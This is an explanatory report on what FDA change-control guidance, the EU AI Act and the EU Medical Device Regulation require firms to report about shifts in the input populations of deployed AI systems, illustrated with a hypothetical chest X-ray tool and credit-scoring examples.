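# What regulatory post-deployment reports should say about changes in input populations

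## What it means to describe a change in an input population

Before an AI system goes into use, someone tests it on a fixed set of cases, such as chest X-rays from a few hospitals or loan applications from earlier years. The cases it receives afterwards are different and keep changing, for example because patients get older, a hospital buys a new scanner or a lender tightens its standards. In post-deployment reporting, the firm responsible for the system reports to a public authority on how it works in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union (through its AI Act) and bank supervisors each address changes in the incoming cases in their own terms.

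An *input population* consists of the people, cases or requests whose data a system receives, and the devices and settings that produce the data. The *reference population* is the fixed population that a firm compares its deployment data with, such as the test set used to support an approval.

Credit lenders replaced their rules for predicting default every few months because the applicants had changed. The statistician David Hand called this change "population drift" in a 2006 essay, *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. In medicine, *Validation is not enough* argues that routine care rarely preserves the conditions under which a clinical system passed its tests, since workflows, record-keeping and care pathways keep changing. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in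 which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Regulators have begun to respond. According to Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, the UK, the EU and the US all shifted part of their oversight of medical AI during 2026 from approval to actual use.

### A hypothetical X-ray tool

An imaginary tool reads chest X-rays and flags signs of disease such as pneumonia. In its approval data, 50% of the exams came from outpatients, 30% from the emergency department and 20% from inpatients. A year later, the exams it receives are 30% outpatient, 45% emergency and 25% inpatient. Each of these groups is a *segment*, meaning a named part of the input population.

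A 20-point fall in the outpatient share may change the images, the amount of disease in them, or both. Technicians often X-ray inpatients in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different kind of image, and emergency patients tend to be sicker than outpatients.

The figures are invented, but gaps of this size occur. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, where 57% of the patients were inpatients and 19% outpatients. The patients there would have differed from the imaginary tool's approval population from the first day of use. Kore and colleagues distinguish this situation, a move to a new place, from drift, which they define as a change in the same place over time. A report has to make clear which of the two it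 describes, because a hospital's patient mix can stay the same and still be far from the mix in the approval data.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify such changes by what changes and what stays the same. X denotes the inputs the system receives (here the image, perhaps with the patient's age), and Y denotes the outcome it predicts (pneumonia or not, default or not). P(X) is the mix of inputs, P(Y) is how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) credits a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues with unifying the vocabulary around three kinds of change.

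In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The change in the X-ray tool's inputs would be purely covariate shift if the tool received more images of the emergency type, but an image with given features were as likely to show pneumonia as before. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of US borrowers with subprime credit scores (below 620) fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. A lending model that takes the score as an input would have received fewer low scores and more high ones, which is a change in P(X) whether or not the risk at each score also changed.

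*Prevalence shift*, or label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, meaning that cases of each kind look the same as before. Dolin and colleagues give the flu season as an example, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses an outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but diseased lungs look the same as before. In credit, *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) describes how late payment rates on US credit cards and auto loans dropped to record lows during the pandemic and then climbed to levels last seen around the 2008 financial crisis. For this to be a pure prevalence shift, the borrowers who fell behind in 2023 would also have to resemble those who fell behind in 2019, which a national rate cannot show.

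*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now goes with a different outcome. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening*, a review of AI in gynecological cancer, gives an example from chest X-rays. Doctors once labeled certain patchy, hazy patterns bacterial pneumonia, but since 2020 they may label them COVID-19 pneumonia. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists revised diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines as further causes, and ranks concept drift as the most severe kind of shift.

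Between late 2019 and 2023, a subprime credit score came to imply something different about repayment, although the limits of the subprime band stayed the same. The delinquency rate on subprime borrowers' auto loans rose from 12% at the end of 2019 to 15% in the third quarter of 2023. Pandemic relief had lifted many people's scores out of the band, and those who remained were riskier on average. When Driscoll and colleagues classified borrowers by their late-2019 scores, the subprime delinquency rate for 2023 was about 10%.

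The kinds of shift overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. In an outbreak where three in ten have it, the probability rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. Pneumonia looks the same as before, so this is a prevalence shift by definition. But P(Y|X) has also changed, and so has P(X), because the shadow now appears on 31% of X-rays instead of 17%. Dolin and colleagues even list changing prevalence among the causes of concept drift. The kinds differ in which quantity stays fixed, and a firm that sees only the images cannot check that. A new scanner makes a shift even harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* uses a separate term, conditional shift,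 for the case in which the same disease looks different from one machine to another.

Several shifts can also happen at once, sometimes with opposite effects. In *Is Household Financial Health Improving?*, Bhutta and Zeballos Doubinko (2026) examine the recent decline in the raw share of US borrowers who are behind on credit cards and other consumer loans. When they compared each of about 245,000 consumers only with themselves over time, they found that the likelihood of delinquency was still rising. They attribute the difference to lenders tightening standards in 2023 and lending to fewer risky households. A bank that tracked only the raw rate would mistake a change in who borrows for better repayment.

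Writers use the term "drift" inconsistently. *Data drift* usually means any change over time in the data a deployed system receives, and Kore and colleagues acknowledge using it for all three kinds. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "concept drift" as the general term, while the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as the same thing. A manufacturer that promises to "monitor for drift" therefore commits itself to little, because it could mean monitoring the images, the rate of disease, or the relation between the two. It cannot verify that relation without true diagnoses, which often come late or never.

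### Detection and description

*Detection* is a yes-or-no finding about whether deployment data differ from the reference population. Firms can produce many such findings automatically, and these are easy to mistake for information about the change itself.

Suppose a firm holds a million records from the reference period and a million from the current one, and one segment's share has gone from 50% to 50.5%. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

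z = (0.505 − 0.500) / √(0.5025 × 0.4975 × 2/1,000,000) ≈ 0.005 / 0.00071 ≈ 7

By convention, anything beyond about 2 counts as statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a value of 7 less than once in a hundred billion tries. So the change is real, but it is too small to matter for almost any purpose.

Small samples cause the opposite error. If the X-ray tool processes 500 exams in each period and the inpatient share rises from 20% to 25%, z is only about 1.9 and the difference is not statistically significant, although the change is ten times as large. Kore and colleagues found this with real images when they gradually raised the proportion of male patients. With samples of 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, whereas with 4,000 images, a 40% increase brought it under 0.05. A smaller clinic might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

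The test of proportions examines a named segment, while tests on images typically compare many numerical features at once and return a single p-value, which can show that something changed but not what. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) sorted detection algorithms by the information they provide. All of them could identify when a change occurred, most of those that compare data distributions could also measure its severity, and only a few could locate it in the data.

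A monitor's alarm does not mean that the system has got worse. At the Mississauga hospitals, a monitor that combined images and model outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's AUROC (a standard measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones) barely changed. In a controlled experiment reported in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers, six times in all, by amounts calculated to leave every output the same. A monitor on the representations raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the outputs never did. The first monitor correctly detected a change in the representations, but nobody could have inferred harm to patients from its alarms.

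*CredWise* (2026) measures shifts in loan data with the population stability index (PSI), a single number for how far a distribution has moved. It likewise cautions that the results do not establish that the model's performance has declined or what caused the shift. Dolin and colleagues propose separate formal tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set beforehand.

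### The five questions

A *description* of a change says what a test result leaves out. It answers five questions, shown here for the X-ray tool.

1. Which inputs moved? The source of the exams did. Patient age, scanner model and image settings may have moved along with it, and the manufacturer would have to check them.
2. How far? Outpatient exams fell from 50% to 30% of the total, emergency exams rose from 30% to 45%, and inpatient exams rose from 20% to 25%.
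3. In which segments? The totals could hide a local event. If one hospital out of ten supplied all the additional emergency exams, the other nine may have seen no change worth reporting.
4. Why? The emergency department may have become busier, or outpatient work may have gone to a clinic that does not use the tool. A software update could also have changed which exams reach it. The percentages would look the same in every case.
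5. With what effect? The answer is whether the tool now misses more disease or raises more false alarms, overall and within each segment. Averages can mislead here: when Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, scores averaged over 14 findings moved by less than 3%, and scores for single findings were more sensitive.

Cause and effect are the hardest of these to establish, and the choice of remedy depends on them. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, considers what a bank should do when a credit model becomes worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The drop may come from sampling noise, a different mix of products, covariate shift within those products, or real deterioration of the model. Depending on the cause, the right response ranges from no action to building a new model.

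*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The live data had shifted enough that the system's decision threshold needed recalibration. A report that said only "drift detected" would have been true, but it would not have helped a hospital decide where to set the threshold.

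### Three kinds of document

Answers to the five questions can sit in different documents, and a regulator's view depends on which.

A plan approved in advance can fix the reference population, name the segments and set the size of change that triggers a review, but it cannot contain findings because no change has happened yet. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* outlines such a plan for medical devices. It includes procedures for identifying, characterizing and assessing changes in performance, a search for causes such as shifts in the input data, and steps for making corrections. For the X-ray tool, the plan might commit the manufacturer to counting exams by source every month and investigating any source whose share of exams changes by more than ten percentage points.

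A periodic report goes to the regulator at set intervals and contains results. The figures of 30%, 45% and 25% would appear here, with whatever the manufacturer has learned about their cause and their effect on accuracy.

A record kept for inspection stays with the firm. It holds the monthly counts, the test outputs and notes from whoever looked into them, and it is often far more detailed than anything the firm sends out. But the regulator has to ask for it. If the rules require only a plan and a record, the regulator knows that the manufacturer promised to watch the mix of exams, but doesn't learn that emergency exams make up 45% of it until an inspector opens the manufacturer's files.

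## What the FDA asks manufacturers to say

The FDA's most detailed questions about input populations concern the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), which a manufacturer writes before its AI device goes on sale. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer wants to make to the device later and the tests each change must pass. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new marketing submission. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without one.

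Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI devices. The agency issued this guidance in December 2024 and replaced it with an updated edition in August 2025. In FDA's webinar for industry, *Final Guidance* (2025), Jessica Paulsen of the agency's device center called the PCCP "a fully optional mechanism". Manufacturers can still file a submission for each significant change instead.

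Both editions divide a plan into the same three parts. So does IMDRF (2026), a document from the forum where national device regulators coordinate their rules.

### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool expects to receive more emergency exams and wants to be able to retrain the tool on them.

The plan would begin with the *Description of Modifications*, which lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device must reach. The FDA recommends a short list of specific, testable changes. Those that may qualify include retraining on new data from the population the device already covers, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding a claim about a particular subpopulation once the manufacturer has enough data on it. Extending the tool from adults to children would probably not qualify, because the FDA believes it could rarely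 judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for a new use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether all hospitals will get the same version and, if not, which local conditions justify the difference.

The *Modification Protocol* sets out the methods and has four components:

- Data management covers how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test cases away from training.
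- Retraining practices cover which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining.
- Performance evaluation covers the metrics, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed beforehand.
- Update procedures cover how new versions reach hospitals, what users learn about them and how the manufacturer monitors the device afterwards.

The manufacturer tests each new version against the original device as well as the latest version. Without the comparison to the original, a series of updates could each be slightly worse than the last but within tolerance, and add up to a large loss. If a change fails its tests because of the plan itself, the manufacturer records the failure and leaves the change out.

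In the *Impact Assessment*, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, of each change and then of all the changes together. For example, retraining on emergency exams might make the X-ray tool worse on outpatients, and the manufacturer would explain which tests would detect that.

The FDA illustrates the process with an imaginary alarm for intensive care units that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained version that meets both conditions can be used immediately. In a second scenario, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contains no tests of prediction, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

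In both scenarios, the software changes. A PCCP governs modifications to the software, so it does not apply when only the patients change. It addresses input populations mainly through the data used for retraining and testing.

### Questions about the population

In an appendix to the guidance, the FDA lists example questions to help manufacturers write the protocol. It notes that some will not apply to every device. The question numbers and wording below are from the December 2024 edition.

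In question 1.a.2, the FDA asks about the intended distribution of a new data set across patient characteristics such as sex, age, race, weight and disease, and across the sites, machines and imaging protocols that produce the data. It also asks whether this distribution represents the *intended use population*, meaning the patients for whom the device is authorized. In question 1.a.4, it gives inpatient and outpatient care as an example of a variation that a manufacturer might sample separately. The X-ray manufacturer could answer both questions with the mix of exams in its approval data. The FDA would then have a clear description of a reference population before the tool went on sale.

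In Question 1.d.4, the FDA comes closest to requesting a measured comparison. It asks for descriptive statistics on each data set, such as the range, mean and median of patient characteristics, and for their similarity to the intended use population. That population is usually a definition, such as adults with suspected lung disease, and nobody has counted the people who fit it. The manufacturer therefore has to estimate their average age or the share who are emergency patients from another source, which the FDA does not specify.

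In question 1.a.8, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will keep its data sets relevant as patients, diseases, clinical practice and imaging technology change. The FDA is asking for a strategy, which need not include any findings. For example, a manufacturer could reply that it will add the past year's exams to its test set every January, and then do so for years without telling the FDA how the new exams differed from the old ones.

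In the protocol, the manufacturer runs two versions of the software on the same cases, which isolates the effect of the update. With a refreshed test set, it could also isolate the effect of a population change on performance by running one version on both the old and new cases. The FDA does not ask for this second comparison.

In section 4.d of the appendix, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a risk-based plan to monitor performance in use and, if not, why a plan is unnecessary. A manufacturer can therefore propose no special monitoring if it justifies the choice. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will identify changes in performance in patient subpopulations, what it will do if it discovers a high-risk group it had not recognized, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. Good answers to these questions could be more useful than a count of exams, because the manufacturer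 would find out if the tool had begun to miss more pneumonia in emergency patients, even if nobody had noticed that their share had risen.

The guidance repeats a short list of population characteristics many times: race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, "or others, as appropriate". The list has "gender" instead of "sex" in a transcript of FDA (2024) published by the consultancy Innolitics, though the FDA's own file bears the same date and has "sex". A footnote in the 2024 edition also recommended a longer list from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with characteristics such as religion, disability and veteran status. The August 2025 update probably removed this footnote, since it dropped references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's trade newsletter, *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). The difference between the two lists matters little for the X-ray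 tool, because neither includes the source of the exam or the type of X-ray machine, which appear only under "intended environments" and in the appendix.

### Drift as a trigger

The word "drift" appears twice in the main text and appendix questions of the 2024 edition, both times as an example of something that might trigger retraining. Question 2.b.1 lists it with two other triggers, new data reaching a certain size and a fixed period passing. The manufacturer names its triggers in advance, but the FDA does not ask which inputs had changed when a trigger was met, how much or why.

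A manufacturer would often need to find out what changed anyway, because it can hardly collect the right data for retraining otherwise. The statistics in question 1.d.4 would describe the data it collected. If those data came from consecutive recent patients, the statistics would also describe the current population. But manufacturers often enrich their data with cases they need more of. If the X-ray manufacturer deliberately made emergency exams half of its new training set, that 50% would not show that emergency exams make up 45% of what the tool receives in use.

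A trigger also doesn't have to lead to retraining. A manufacturer can decide against making a listed change without the FDA treating that as a departure from the plan. The X-ray manufacturer could observe drift, keep the old model and still be following its PCCP, although it would still have general duties to handle complaints and correct faults.

The August 2025 edition may go further. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary of that edition by two lawyers, lists detecting drifts among the tasks of monitoring. The monitoring questions in the 2024 edition don't use the word "drift", so it may be the lawyers' own paraphrase. Even if the FDA did add it, a manufacturer could detect a drift without describing it, as the monitors on the Mississauga X-rays showed.

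### What binds the manufacturer

The FDA's guidance consists of recommendations, so a manufacturer may skip any of these questions or propose another approach. In the guidance, "should" means that something is suggested but not required. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the same principle from the August 2025 edition.

The FDA has the most influence while it reviews the submission. Its reviewers can ask the manufacturer to revise a plan, and if they still find the plan deficient, the agency may authorize the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A manufacturer that wants the freedom to update its device therefore has a reason to answer the reviewers' questions even when the law doesn't require it to.

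Once the FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer must follow it. If the manufacturer does not or cannot, the FDA counts this as a deviation, which generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded". These legal terms mean roughly, in this context, that the manufacturer is selling a device without the authorization it needs. The FDA can respond by having the devices seized or by seeking a court injunction. Failing to follow an authorized plan can have the same consequence under the 2025 edition, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

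The protection this offers depends on what the manufacturer's plan says. A plan for the X-ray tool that only promised to monitor for drift would be hard to violate. If the plan instead included the monthly counts and the ten-point trigger described earlier, the manufacturer would have to investigate the 20-point fall in the outpatient share and the 15-point rise in the emergency share, but not the 5-point rise in the inpatient share. A manufacturer that stopped counting or ignored the results would be violating its plan.

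Section 515C also lets the FDA require a plan to include performance requirements for the changes and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. The notification requirement is the closest the PCCP rules come to a compulsory report on a device in use. But it applies only if the device malfunctions in some way, so a large change in the patients with no visible effect on performance would not trigger it.

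### What stays in the files and what reaches the FDA

One stated goal of a PCCP's Modification Protocol is that the manufacturer still produces the information it would otherwise have submitted to the FDA. Instead of submitting it, the manufacturer keeps this information in its *quality system*, the procedures and records it uses to control design, production and complaints. It must keep the records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years after release.

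The other information the FDA receives depends partly on how the device reached the market. Manufacturers of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA) and must file periodic reports afterwards. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require routine annual reports. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that pose less risk than those needing a PMA.

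For the X-ray tool, the FDA could learn about a change in the exams through these channels:

| Channel | When | What the FDA would learn about the exams |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing submission with a PCCP | Before sale | The intended mix of the manufacturer's data: 50% outpatient, 30% emergency, 20% inpatient |
| Quality system records | Throughout use | The current mix, if the manufacturer counts it and an inspector looks |
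| Periodic report (PMA devices) | Usually once a year | Changes to the device that needed no submission; the mix of exams only if a condition of approval covers it |
| Adverse event report | After a death, a serious injury or certain malfunctions | The circumstances of a single case |
| Surveillance under section 522 | After an FDA order | Whatever the order covers |
| Next marketing submission | When the manufacturer wants a change outside the plan | A summary of earlier changes and current performance |

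Adverse event reports are a poor way to find out about populations. The FDA receives them case by case, without the number of patients on whom the device worked, so it cannot calculate an error rate for emergency patients or any other group. Many of a diagnostic tool's errors are also never reported. If the X-ray tool misses a pneumonia and a radiologist catches it an hour later, the patient may come to no harm. In question 4.d.8, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will track misdiagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event, but the resulting list would stay with the manufacturer.

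Section 522 of the Act gives the FDA the more direct power to order a manufacturer to carry out surveillance of certain devices already on the market, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. In an order for the X-ray tool, the FDA could ask what share of its exams now comes from emergency departments and how much disease the tool misses there. But the FDA would need a reason to issue the order, and the facts that might provide one are in the manufacturer's files.

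Inspectors can read those files, but the FDA has fewer staff than it used to. An August 2025 ProPublica analysis, cited in the FDA Group's newsletter, found that the agency had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections since the start of the Trump administration. The device center had shrunk by more than 20% and the inspections office by 16%.

After a change under a PCCP, the FDA recommends that the device's public labeling summarize current performance and describe the training, tuning and test data behind the change. Hospitals and the FDA could then compare those data with the hospitals' own patients. This recommendation does not apply if the manufacturer never updates the software, however much the patient population changes.

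### Testing in particular groups after authorization

The FDA has required population-specific evidence when authorizing a device. In January 2024 it authorized DermaSensor through the De Novo route. This handheld device shines light on a suspicious skin lesion to help primary care doctors decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The studies before authorization included few melanomas from demographic groups in which melanoma is relatively rare. The FDA required the manufacturer to test the device's performance further after launch in patients representative of the US population, including these groups.

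The FDA specified the patient groups of interest and required performance results, which is much more specific than a promise to monitor for drift. But it ordered the tests to fill a gap it already knew about in 2024, the limited evidence for certain patients. Such a study can show how well the device works in each group, but it would not necessarily reveal that the mix of patients has changed since launch.

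A similar condition for the X-ray tool might require separate figures for emergency and inpatient exams. This would be valuable if the FDA foresaw, when it authorized the tool, that these patients could become the majority, rising from 50% to 70% of exams. If the FDA had expected the tool to be used mainly for outpatients, it would have had little reason to ask for separate figures.

### A draft and a request for comment

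Two later documents deal with monitoring more generally. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the whole life cycle of AI devices, including those without a PCCP. Under the draft, a manufacturer that relies on monitoring to control risks would describe its monitoring plan in the submission, including the elements Fenwick outlines, such as characterizing changes in performance and looking for their causes.

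This goes beyond the questions in the PCCP guidance, since a manufacturer that characterizes a change and looks for its cause has much of what it needs to describe it. But the draft covers what to put in a marketing submission, so the FDA would again receive the manufacturer's method but not its results. The FDA's device center put the draft on its list of guidance to finalize in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, though the final guidance would still consist of recommendations.

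The draft also shows why a reference population can be hard to find. In the transcript published by Innolitics, the FDA explains that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to an older device without AI if it has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The older device has no training or test data to compare later patients with, so the reference population has to come from the new manufacturer's own tests.

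In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its request, the one that treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as the same thing, proposed no new duties. The law firm Sterne Kessler lists the six topics on which the agency sought comments until December 1, 2025:

- performance metrics and indicators
- methods and infrastructure for evaluation in real use
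- sources and quality of post-market data
- triggers for monitoring and protocols for responding
- interaction between people and AI, and the experience of users
- other considerations and best practices

The fourth topic has the same structure as the PCCP guidance, in which the manufacturer responds when something crosses a threshold. None of the six topics is specifically about describing a change in the patients, although a reply about metrics or data sources could well include it. Devices based on generative AI, which can receive almost any text or image as input, are covered in a separate discussion paper, The FDA Group reports.

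## What the EU AI Act asks providers to say

The European Union's AI Act covers many kinds of product, so its monitoring rules are more general than the FDA's. They apply to *high-risk* systems, which form two groups. The first contains systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The second contains products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I, including the law on medical devices. The X-ray tool would belong to the second group. Most of the Act's duties fall on the *provider*, the firm that places a system on the market, and some on the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as a hospital.

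### Article 72

Article 72 contains the main monitoring duty. Under the amended wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must set up a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must use it to actively collect, document and analyze relevant performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act's technical requirements.

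The words "drift", "input" and "population" do not appear in the article. The X-ray tool's provider could track how many cases of pneumonia the tool misses, never count exams by source, and still reasonably claim to comply. But if the misses increased, the provider would not know whether the tool was doing worse on the same kinds of exam or receiving harder ones.

Monitoring must follow a *post-market monitoring plan*, which is part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan and a list of the elements it had to contain by February 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that requirement. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on July 24, 2026. The Commission must now issue guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027. The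 recitals, which explain a law's purpose, call this template "voluntary" in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026).

Article 72 does not require the provider to send its results to anyone. It creates a plan and a record, but no periodic report.

### When the duties begin

The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, such as the X-ray tool. The Official Journal text attributes the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as applying in part, with full effect in 2028.

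These dates cover the three sections of Chapter III that define high-risk systems and set out the technical requirements and most of firms' duties. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, a policy tracker entry, therefore treats the monitoring duty as applying to Annex I products since August 2, 2026. The wording permits this reading, but providers would then have to evaluate their compliance with requirements that do not yet bind them, for a class of systems whose definition does not yet apply. The duty can require little in practice until the postponed sections take effect.

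Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, a system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale. If the X-ray tool's provider sold its first copy in 2027, it could sell the same design to new hospitals in 2029 without taking on these duties.

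The tool would remain exempt even if the outpatient share fell to 5%, because a change in the patients is not a change in the design. If the provider responded by retraining the model on emergency exams, however, that might count as a significant design change and bring the tool under the Act. This gives providers a small incentive to ignore a shift. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. Whether this applies to a tool sold to public hospitals would depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

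### Duties that concern the input population

A covered provider must evaluate whether it still complies with the technical requirements, several of which concern the people or cases a system receives.

Article 10 requires the provider's training, validation and test sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the geographical and functional setting. The Omnibus changed other paragraphs of Article 10 but left these requirements in place.

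It is unclear whether Article 10 obliges a provider to re-examine its data when the population changes. On a narrow reading, it concerns the data sets used in development, and a change in patients cannot make those sets unrepresentative if the tool's intended purpose stays the same. The purpose of a tool for adults with suspected lung disease, for example, always included emergency patients. On a broader reading, Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate *continuous* compliance, so the provider must check whether a test set with 50% outpatients still represents a population with 30%. Article 15 somewhat supports the broader reading because it requires accuracy and robustness to be consistent throughout a system's life. A provider would struggle to show this for the X-ray tool using a test set with 30% emergency department exams when the real share is 45%. But it might be able to do so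 by reporting results separately for each source of exams, without collecting a new test set.

The instructions for use contain the most detailed public-facing description of the reference population. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to include the accuracy the provider measured and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also include performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data. For the X-ray tool, the instructions could give separate results for portable and fixed machines and warn that portable images are harder to read. The provider initially decides whether that is appropriate. Article 13 also covers changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its initial assessment, roughly like the FDA's predetermined change control plan.

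The system's logs could show what the population looks like now. *Article 12*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events relevant to post-market monitoring. The Act sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, which must record the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for medical tools, and if the X-ray tool's log recorded only the time of each exam and the tool's output, nobody could use it to count emergency patients. The appliedAI Institute's practitioner guide, *Record-keeping*, treats drift detection as a way to carry out the monitoring that Article 12 refers to. That is sensible engineering advice, but the provider would first have to log data that could reveal drift.

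### What hospitals have to do

The provider often cannot see the patients, so a lot depends on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that controls the input data to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This is the Act's most direct rule about live data. A hospital controls which exams it sends to the tool and how its technicians take the images, but it does not choose who arrives in its emergency department. The rule would bar the hospital from sending children's X-rays to a tool meant for adults. It would probably not apply to a growing share of emergency patients, since the intended purpose covers them however large their share.

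Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, "where relevant", inform the provider. A provider that wants a monthly count of exams by source can therefore ask for it in the instructions. This may be its most practical way to learn about the population, although a hospital could dispute whether a particular count was relevant. If a hospital has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the authority and either the provider or the distributor. This is one of the few ways an authority could learn of a changed population without asking, but it applies only once someone suspects harm.

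The deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the example, the mix of exams changed over a year. If the hospital deleted its logs after six months, an investigator at the end of the year could compare recent exams with the approval data, but could not see when the mix had changed. The deleted logs could have shown whether the change was a sudden jump in the third month, which might point to a software update that sent different exams to the tool, or a gradual rise, which might point to a busier emergency department.

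Some characteristics are harder to count because they are sensitive. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets both providers and deployers process data on characteristics such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may not pass the data to other parties and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A hospital using this permission could not send the provider its patients' records. It could presumably send totals, since counts of large groups are not normally personal data. It would need to keep those totals to repeat the comparison a year later.

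### The technical documentation

Annex IV lists what the provider's technical documentation must contain, including the main characteristics of the training and test data. In the items reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must also describe relevant changes it has made to the system over its life, describe how it evaluates performance after launch, and include the monitoring plan. None of these items covers changes in the population the system is used on. The FDA's plans for software changes have the same gap.

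The European Commission's *Recital 71* says providers should keep the documentation up to date throughout the system's life. But they could revise the monitoring plan every year and still leave the findings in a separate file. Smaller firms may also provide all the Annex IV documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.

Some of these duties could be reduced for medical devices before they take effect. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection and the corresponding AI Act duties can be limited. It can limit the rules on data, logs and instructions, but not Article 72 or deployers' duties under Article 26.

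### The medical device report

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires a periodic report that describes the population using a device, and the AI Act has no such requirement. Under Article 86, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must prepare a *periodic safety update report*. It summarizes what they have learned from devices in use, their conclusions about benefits and risks, and any corrective action. It must also give the volume of sales, an estimate of the size and other characteristics of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often the device is used.

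Neither the FDA's guidance on change plans nor Article 72 of the AI Act includes such a direct request for facts about the current population. But "the population using the device" could mean the radiologists who use the X-ray tool, although patients are the more sensible reading in a safety report. The Regulation also does not list the characteristics to include, so the manufacturer could give the number of patients and their average age and leave out the source of the exams. The manufacturer does not have to compare the population with the one in its approval data either.

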